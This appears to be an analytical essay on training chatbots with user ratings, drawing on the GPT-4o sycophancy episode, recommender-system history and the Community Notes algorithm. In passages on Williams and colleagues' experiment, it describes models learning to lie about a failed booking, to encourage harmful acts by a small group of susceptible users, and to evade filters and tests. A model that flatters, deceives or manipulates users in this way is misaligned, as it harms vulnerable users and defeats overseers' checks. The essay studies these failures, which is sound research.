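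*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a later *New York Times* investigation, is more definite about the cause. Drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, it reports that OpenAI's own teams traced the problem to training that gave too much weight to conversations users liked. In live tests, users preferred responses from this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate people, but OpenAI put the metrics ahead of that objection.

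The return visits are particularly awkward for the optimistic view. In the potato chip and feed model, coming back is the considered choice, so it is better evidence of what users want than staying longer. But with HH, daily return visits agreed with the votes.

The public reaction was quite different. The most vocal users complained at once, and one got the chatbot to say that a cafe serving soggy cereal "has potential". Users' complaints, rather than their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, helped expose the fault within two days. Flattery may be pleasant in a single reply but grating after a weekend of it. People may also have recognized it more easily in screenshots of other people's chats than in praise of their own ideas. Or the people who complained may not have been typical.

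The rollback didn't end the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that the restored version, from late March, was among those that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because it was better at math, science and coding than its predecessor. The two reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. Not all of the cases were connected with HH, and such reporting can't establish how many of the crises would have happened anyway.

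### User signals after GPT-4o

OpenAI's reliance on user signals to train GPT-4o, a model now long out of date, went well beyond one update. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* that GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to training on users' choices between pairs of responses, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Engineers still used the choices for later updates, although some staff warned that giving them too much weight could make the model unsafe.

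GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. It was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. In December, according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, Altman called for "better use of user signals".

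OpenAI has also combined such signals with others. *Introducing GPT‑5* says OpenAI trains its router, the component that decides which model answers a prompt, on users' preferences, on when they switch models, and on measured correctness. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian article from October 2026, reported that OpenAI was increasingly emphasizing that ChatGPT should disagree with users when that is warranted. Neither source gives the weight of users' ratings in current training, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI now relies on them more or less than it did in 2025.

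### Singling out susceptible users

Both the hearts and the GPT-4o update changed how a chatbot treated people in general, so testers could notice the change. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied a possibility that is harder to notice. They trained small models, now old, on thumbs ratings from users simulated by another language model, and repeated the cycle of conversation, rating and training several times.

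The first experiments used settings where harmful behavior would earn good ratings from every user. In one, the chatbot has to book a trip, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded. In other settings, it encouraged people who wanted to use drugs or commit theft, and endorsed users' political views, however extreme. The starting model had gone through safety training and rarely did any of this, apart from agreeing with users about politics.

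It is unrealistic to assume that every user would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to do something harmful, especially when the chatbot gives something like therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a version of the experiment in which only 2 percent of users would reward this and the other 98 percent preferred sound advice. The trained model encouraged the 2 percent and gave sound advice to nearly everyone else.

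A large sensible majority didn't prevent this because the formula for training applies to each prompt separately. Suppose harmful encouragement is worth +1 when a susceptible user rates it and −1 when anyone else does. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, the average reward is:

0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × (−1) = −0.96

Training then suppresses the encouragement. But if the prompts reveal which group a user belongs to, encouraging susceptible users earns a reward of +1, and ratings from the other 98 percent don't affect how the model treats those users. In the experiment, the prompts described the user, and the descriptions of susceptible users implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The model also targeted susceptible users when the descriptions differed in other ways. Real chatbots have similar information in a user's messages and stored memories.

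Training on user ratings can teach a model to exploit the particular weaknesses of each kind of user. Ratings from annotators mostly don't create this risk, because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its response and can only learn behavior that works on annotators in general.

The experiment's main limitation is that it involved no real people. The researchers designed the settings so that harmful behavior would earn ratings, and they call one of the settings unrealistic. The experiment is strong evidence that training can teach a model to find a small susceptible group, if the group exists and can be identified from its messages, but it provides no evidence of how large such a group is. *Who's in Charge?* found that users who had acted on false beliefs gave Claude more thumbs up than average, which makes it plausible that such a group exists.

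### Where sycophancy comes from

Recent work suggests that models can become sycophantic before they are trained on ratings. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models whose developers had published versions from each stage of training: pre-training on large amounts of text, fine-tuning on example responses, and training on preferences between responses. On three tests of sycophancy, the fine-tuned models already scored at least 92 percent as high as they did after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and left it unchanged or lowered it in the other five.

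This fits the theory better than it first appears to, because Shapira and colleagues predict an increase only where the reward gap favors agreement, and they found such a gap on a minority of prompts. Their formula also applies only if the model already produces some agreeing responses. Earlier training supplies those responses, and training on preferences makes them more or less common. But none of the three models was a product trained on its own users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the study can't show how strongly those ratings would affect a model.

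Measured sycophancy also depends on how strongly a model favors its original answer. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, point out that a model changes its answer only if the user's claim pushes it by more than that answer's lead over the alternative. If a claim pushes a model 1.5 units toward a wrong answer, a model that favors the right answer by 2 units keeps it, while one that favors it by only 1 unit switches. Later training tends to make models more certain, so they can appear less sycophantic while giving the user's claim just as much weight.

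Yao and colleagues separated the two effects in 13 versions of open models. The pre-trained models already deferred to claims in the question, but they mostly kept their answers when the user merely objected. Every version with further training gave in to objections more often than the pre-trained model it came from, even at the same level of certainty. Further training includes fine-tuning on examples as well as on preferences, so the comparison doesn't show how much preferences contributed.

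Sycophancy starts before a model is trained on ratings, so a company that stopped using ratings would still have a sycophantic model to correct. But this doesn't make it safe to add a reward that favors sycophancy.

### Moderate weights, other rewards and release checks

Defenders of user ratings can accept most of this evidence and still support training on them, because a company can give ratings a small weight, balance them with other rewards and test the result before release. After the rollback, OpenAI still described the thumbs signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

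A small weight does help. With two rewards, the gap that drives training is:

total gap = gap in the other reward + weight × gap in the ratings

If the other reward is 0.3 higher for correction and the ratings are 0.5 higher for agreement, the total reward still favors correction as long as the ratings are weighted below 0.6. The ratings can then still contribute information about clarity or usefulness. But a company can only find that threshold if it has measured both gaps, and the threshold differs across kinds of conversation.

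Meta's lower weight shows how uneven the benefit is. It reduced helpfulness by less than a third as much as the higher weight did and produced no obvious reward hacking. But it led to about three fifths of the higher weight's increase in goodbyes and all of its increase in safety violations, with only about a third of its increase in hearts. The gain in hearts is also uncertain, with a margin of error from under 1 percent to almost 19 percent.

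Other rewards help if they penalize the faults that ratings encourage. A test that runs a program will reject code that doesn't work, even if users like the explanation. A reward model trained on annotators' votes is a weaker safeguard against flattery, since *From Preference Data to Personalization* found annotators in one major dataset no better than Arena's visitors at avoiding undeserved agreement. It also matters how rewards are combined. Han and colleagues suggest counting predicted hearts only when a response has a high helpfulness score, instead of adding the two. A needless goodbye would then earn no reward, but a friendly farewell to someone who is leaving still could.

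Williams and colleagues tried two further safeguards. Mixing ordinary safety examples into training did little to stop the harmful behavior, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking example, this filter stopped the chatbot from lying about the booking, but the chatbot then began to talk users out of their trips, asking, for instance, whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. These replies got past the filter and still avoided the bad rating that came with admitting the error.

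Release checks are the last defense, and the GPT-4o update is evidence both for and against them. The live test failed because it measured the same approval that the model had been trained to earn. If HH was better at pleasing users, the test could only confirm that. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that such tests mainly track whether people keep using a product, so choosing the winner itself optimizes for retention.

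The expert testers, by contrast, noticed the problem. They were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's written guidelines for model behavior well, so they could compare the model with them. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behavior block a release even when the live tests look good. The April update would probably have failed a sycophancy test, and a test for a known fault is far more informative than another million thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

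Such tests are less reliable against faults that appear only with certain users. The manipulative models in the experiment by Williams and colleagues scored about the same as the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, with no difference when only 2 percent of users were susceptible. Mixing in safety examples improved some scores, but the harmful behavior continued. A company would have to examine conversations with users like those whose ratings it trained on, and look at the small groups separately, to find this behavior.

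Moderate use of ratings is therefore defensible, but it loses much of the original argument's appeal, which was that a company could learn what good behavior is from ratings at almost no cost. To use ratings safely, the company must already know where users tend to reward the wrong thing, keep ratings from deciding those cases, and pay for checks that don't depend on what users like.

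## What recommender systems show about steering by users' reactions

Recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos each user sees, learned from users' reactions long before chatbots did. Their owners have tested different ways of using those reactions on very large numbers of people, sometimes for years. Leaked documents and outside audits have made some of the results public.

Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, summarize this experience after a workshop with people from seven major platforms. Most platforms predict how likely a user is to react to an item in various ways, then rank items mainly by a weighted sum of those predictions:

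score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

Each weight sets how much a reaction counts. Ranking posts by weighted reactions is good at keeping people on a site. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users feeds sorted roughly by time instead. Over the next three months, those users spent 20 percent less time on Facebook and 10 percent less on Instagram.

### Facebook's weights for comments and anger

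In January 2018, Facebook announced a new ranking for its News Feed. *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* (Mosseri, 2018) presented it as a shift toward connecting with people and away from consuming media in isolation. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of internal documents, reports that Facebook was also responding to a decline in commenting and sharing. Facebook measured the success of the change in points, with 1 for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction and 30 for a significant comment.

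Time spent on the site fell, as Facebook had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from close friends more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. Yet when Facebook surveyed users that summer, many felt the quality of their feeds had gone down.

One reason is that people comment on what they dislike as well as what they like. BuzzFeed's chief executive told Facebook about a post on things white people say. It had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed for writing it or arguing with each other about race. Under the point system, a significant comment counted thirty times as much as a like, even if it was a complaint.

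Emoji reactions had a similar flaw. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, a *Washington Post* investigation, report how much they counted in the ranking compared with a like:

| Date | Angry | Love and sad |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji shows a stronger response than pressing like because it takes more effort. Suppose a user has a 10 percent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 3 percent chance of choosing the angry emoji for a rumor about a politician. If an angry reaction counts five times as much as a like, the rumor scores 0.15 and the photo 0.10, so the rumor appears first.

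The angry users may have pressed the emoji because they recognized that the rumor was false, but Facebook counted their disapproval as a reason to show similar posts. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had encouraged people to use the angry reaction to signal dislike. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on posts with misinformation, toxic political content or low-quality news.

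The Cato Institute criticized the *Post*'s emphasis on anger, pointing out that the other emoji had the same weight and that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often. Anger did contribute little to the total, but it could still decide the rank of posts that drew a lot of it, and those were disproportionately the harmful ones. When Facebook cut the angry emoji's weight to zero, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and they were as active as before. Facebook adjusted other weights in the same period, so this change may not account for the whole improvement. Still, the company seems to have gained little by treating anger as approval.

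The people who wrote posts adapted to the ranking too. BuzzFeed's chief executive wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 percent negative. Premise 5 fails here because, even if users' reactions had been a good guide to the posts of 2017, rewarding those reactions produced different posts. It is uncertain how much of the anger came from the ranking. About fourteen months later, Nieman Lab reported that articles on divisive topics had risen, but noted that they might have done so without an algorithmic boost.

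Facebook tried to limit the damage by halving the scores of posts its systems judged harmful. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but some reached a billion, and half a billion still put a post at the top of the feed. A safety penalty on a chatbot's reward could fail in the same way if the rest of the reward can grow without limit.

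### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether people want to see the tweets that Twitter's ranking predicts they will react to. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each person, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

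The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and they left readers with a somewhat worse opinion of those opponents. Participants' choice of accounts to follow can't explain the extra anger, because the recent tweets came from those accounts.

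Participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Overall, they slightly preferred the ranked tweets to the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the recent political ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Engagement was therefore a tolerable guide to what people wanted in general but misleading for politics, which an average over all tweets would have hidden. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed.

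The researchers then built a third feed for each participant from the ten tweets that person most wanted to see. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the ranked feed. It was also less hostile, but almost entirely because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The feed was less partisan too, mainly because it left out tweets from the other side.

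This drawback may be avoidable. The third feed could draw on only about twenty tweets per person, half of them chosen by Twitter's ranking. When the researchers broke ties by whether tweets were hostile to opponents, the feed contained much less hostility without showing more tweets from the reader's own side. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) also found a smaller drawback. Young adults arranged their own news feeds, which resembled an engagement-maximizing feed even less than random feeds did, yet exposure to opposing views stayed at a similar level. Participants had said they wanted politically diverse perspectives, a preference that is easier to act on when arranging a whole feed than when judging one tweet at a time.

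### YouTube's changes of target

YouTube has changed what it measures several times, usually after finding a flaw in the previous measure. In 2008, according to YouTube, it ranked videos by overall popularity, but few people watched the ones it promoted. It later personalized its recommendations using clicks. By 2011 it had noticed that someone looking for footage of a Wimbledon match might click on several videos that seemed to offer it but instead showed fans talking in their bedrooms.

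In 2012 YouTube added watch time to the signals behind its recommendations, so a video that people quickly abandoned would count for less. Views immediately fell by 20 percent, but Cunningham and colleagues cite YouTube's report that retention (how many people keep using the site) rose in the long run.

People can stay up late watching videos they later regret, so watch time has the flaw that Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate with potato chips. A YouTube director quoted by PPC Land gives the example of a viewer who keeps watching for a payoff that never comes. YouTube's *Why We Focus on Watch Time* also describes creators who tried to suit the new measure, some by shortening their videos and others by lengthening them, and explains why neither would necessarily help.

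A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that YouTube had changed the system in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction". Viewers rate some videos from one to five stars, and only time spent on videos rated four or five counts as valued watch time. Because most viewers don't answer, a model predicts the ratings they would have given, much as a chatbot's reward model predicts how people would rate a response. YouTube checks these predictions against answers it kept out of training.

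Satisfaction still doesn't show whether a video is true. A viewer can be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, to use YouTube's example. For such subjects, the company relies on trained evaluators who follow published guidelines, and on experts such as doctors for medical videos. YouTube uses their judgments to train a model that identifies videos close to breaking the site's rules, including many conspiracy theories, and the recommender then demotes those videos. By YouTube's own count, this reduced the time people in the United States spent watching them by 70 percent, counting only recommended videos from channels the viewer didn't subscribe to.

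### Asking users instead of watching them

Cunningham and colleagues explain that a small fraction of users often accounts for most engagement, whereas a survey can go to a random sample. This gives surveys an advantage over a button that is always on the screen, but much of that advantage disappears if few people answer. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese video company Kuaishou shows its survey question on about 0.5 percent of views and gets a click on fewer than 2 percent of those. That is fewer than 100 answers per million views, all from people who chose to respond.

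Kuaishou's engineers gave these answers their own part of the model so that clicks and watch time wouldn't outweigh them. In week-long live tests on two parts of the service, the rate of satisfied answers rose by 0.9 and 0.5 percent, and watch time rose by about half a percent. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) also reports gains in engagement, retention and satisfaction after the company surveyed users about its short videos. Meta told Social Media Today that before the surveys, its recommendations had matched users' true interests only 48.3 percent of the time. At both companies, asking users improved satisfaction without reducing use. But Kuaishou asks while the video is still playing, which is too early to detect later regret.

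Users' feedback also depends on the question they are asked. Cunningham and colleagues report that people answer differently when asked whether they like a post and whether it is good for the world. Facebook found that posts with the largest audiences scored below average on whether they were good for the world. In a 15-day test, it used predicted answers to "Is this post worth your time?" in ranking political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 percent.

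Facebook also learned from the small X that lets users hide a post. Adding predicted dislikes to the ranking raised the share of posts that users called worth their time and reduced inflammatory viral content by 8 to 10 percent. People rarely used such negative controls, but their use was informative, which is further evidence that a company can learn more from complaints than from approval.

Users can also describe the feed they want. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) built feeds from interviews about what people wanted to see. Participants preferred the new feed 48 percent of the time and an ordinary one 29 percent. When a structured manual method replaced the interview, they preferred the new feed 33 percent of the time and the ordinary one 28 percent. A company may therefore learn more from a good conversation about someone's aims than from a form, although many people still preferred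 the ordinary feed.

### Effects that take months to appear

Meta tested versions of its AI characters for a week at a time, but longer tests of feeds show that short tests can favor worse content. Facebook removed some of its quality measures, such as those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4 percent more posts. After two years, Cunningham and colleagues report, they were less active than other users. YouTube saw the same pattern when it demoted tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down by 0.5 percent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group.

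Even a long test of whether people keep using a product doesn't measure its effects on others. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) measured some of these effects in a six-month experiment around the 2024 US presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X or to one of five alternatives. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other party by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. People given the alternatives spent less time on Facebook and Reddit and more on X, by less than half a minute a day in each case.

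One alternative added news from credible and politically diverse sources. It reduced an index of polarization by 0.044 standard deviations, but participants rated their experiences on the sites 0.068 lower. Researchers choosing a ranking by users' satisfaction would have rejected this one, although it was one of the two that reduced polarization most. The other promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, with a similar effect on polarization and no clear loss of satisfaction. Pleasing users doesn't always conflict with improving how they feel about other people, but satisfaction ratings can't show when it does.

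All of these effects are small. Cunningham and colleagues say that changes to a ranking usually move attitudes such as polarization or well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. The experiment also couldn't change rankings on phones, where most social media use takes place, or measure what would happen if writers adapted to the new rankings.

### Community Notes

Community Notes, which Twitter began testing in 2021 under the name Birdwatch, is the most encouraging case of crowd ratings on social media. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to misleading tweets, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. If Twitter simply counted votes, the side with more raters could get its favorite notes displayed. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, all of them at Twitter, describe an algorithm that prevents this. It predicts each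 rating as:

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The term μ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, and i_u is the individual rater's generosity. The rater's viewpoint, f_u, and the note's viewpoint, f_n, are single numbers that can be positive or negative. Their product raises the predicted rating when the signs match and lowers it when they differ. The remaining term, i_n, is the helpfulness that neither the rater's generosity nor viewpoint explains.

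The algorithm works in four steps:

1. It excludes notes with fewer than five ratings and raters who have given fewer than ten.
2. It finds the values of μ, i_u, i_n, f_u and f_n that best fit the remaining ratings, with a penalty for large values.
3. It provisionally labels a note helpful if i_n is at least 0.40, and unhelpful if i_n is −0.08 or less.
4. It removes raters whose early ratings matched these labels less than 66 percent of the time, along with people who often write unhelpful notes, then repeats the calculation.

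The algorithm infers viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom, without any data on people's politics. The penalty is five times as heavy on μ, i_u and i_n as on the viewpoints, so the algorithm explains as much of the ratings as it can by viewpoint first. A note gets a high i_n only if people with different viewpoints find it helpful.

Suppose μ is 0.3, all raters are equally generous, and their viewpoints are either +1 or −1. A partisan note gets 90 ratings from its own side, all helpful, and 10 from the other side, all unhelpful. A second note is helpful to 80 percent of the raters on each side. Leaving the penalty aside:

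- For the partisan note, 0.3 + i_n + f_n = 1 and 0.3 + i_n − f_n = 0, so i_n = 0.2.
- For the second note, f_n = 0 and 0.3 + i_n = 0.8, so i_n = 0.5.

Twitter would display only the second note, even though 90 percent of raters found the partisan note helpful. Its earlier rule, which required 84 percent helpful ratings, would have displayed only the partisan note. Political viewpoint is a common cause of raters' errors, and the algorithm estimates and removes its effect, so more votes from one side can't substitute for agreement from the other.

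To test the result, Wojcik and colleagues showed tweets with and without notes to Twitter users outside the program. In a first large survey, notes that the algorithm had selected made people 41 percent less likely to agree with the misleading tweet, compared with 22 percent for notes that had passed the 84 percent rule. But the team also used that survey to choose the algorithm, and choosing this way tends to overstate the chosen algorithm's effect. In a later survey of 15,935 people, the reduction was 26 percent, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. In live experiments, people who saw notes were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or retweet the tweets.

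These are good results, but they mostly show that notes persuade people. The team didn't compare the selected notes with independent fact-checkers' verdicts, so the surveys don't show how often the notes were right. The live experiments also measured what people did after seeing a note, not how far the tweet had already spread.

Requiring agreement across viewpoints also makes the system slow and leaves many notes without a decision. In the first 45 weeks, volunteers wrote 15,368 notes, and the median note received four ratings, one fewer than it needed. 5,787 notes got a final score, and Twitter would have displayed only those that scored at least 0.40. The team accepted this because it considered displaying a bad note worse than failing to display a good one.

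The algorithm also doesn't remove errors that both sides share. If a confident tone makes everyone overrate a note, the algorithm adds the effect to i_n because viewpoint doesn't explain it. Removing raters who disagree with the provisional labels keeps out careless and hostile ones, but it can also exclude people who are right when most raters are wrong. Predicting what both sides will like isn't enough either. One of the rankings that Stray and colleagues tested used a language model to find political posts that both Republicans and Democrats would value, and it had no clear effect on polarization.

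### How far the comparison with chatbots holds

Facebook, Twitter and YouTube choose among other people's posts and videos, while a chatbot writes its answer for the person who will rate it. This makes premise 5 harder for chatbots to satisfy. When Facebook rewarded anger, it took writers time to notice and change their posts, and some had misgivings. Political parties in Spain told the company they tried to attack their opponents less harshly, but used what worked. Training changes a chatbot's answers directly, and those answers can suit a single user's beliefs. A viral post also reaches people who object to it, but usually only the user sees a chatbot's reply.

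In other ways, chatbot ratings are better evidence than reactions to a feed. A thumbs-down clearly means disapproval, unlike a comment or an angry emoji. Chatbot users generally have a task and can sometimes check the result, as programmers do when they run code, whereas someone who scrolls past a rumor rarely finds out whether it was true. Chatbot users also don't see each other's thumbs-up ratings, so they can't herd as people do when votes are visible. And a chatbot company can train its model to write a better answer, while a recommender can only choose among existing posts.

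The record of social media is therefore most relevant to chatbots that people use for company, entertainment or political discussion, and least relevant to those used for coding. In particular, it is a reason not to treat continued conversation as approval, because a user may be writing back to argue with the chatbot, just as readers commented on BuzzFeed's post to complain about it.

A chatbot company couldn't simply apply the Community Notes algorithm to its thumbs-up ratings. The algorithm needs several people with different viewpoints to rate the same text, and most chatbot replies get one rating at most. Pooling ratings of replies that share a trait could lead the algorithm to reward sycophancy. If left-wing and right-wing users each like replies that endorse their own views, agreeing with the user will seem to have support from both sides.

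The company would have to show the same replies to people with different stakes. For example, people who have let a partner down and people whose partners have let them down could both rate the reply telling the man he did nothing wrong by missing his partner's birthday dinner. If only the first group found it helpful, the algorithm would discount their approval. The company would also need at least ten ratings from each person to estimate their viewpoint, so the method suits a recruited panel better than a thumbs-up button.
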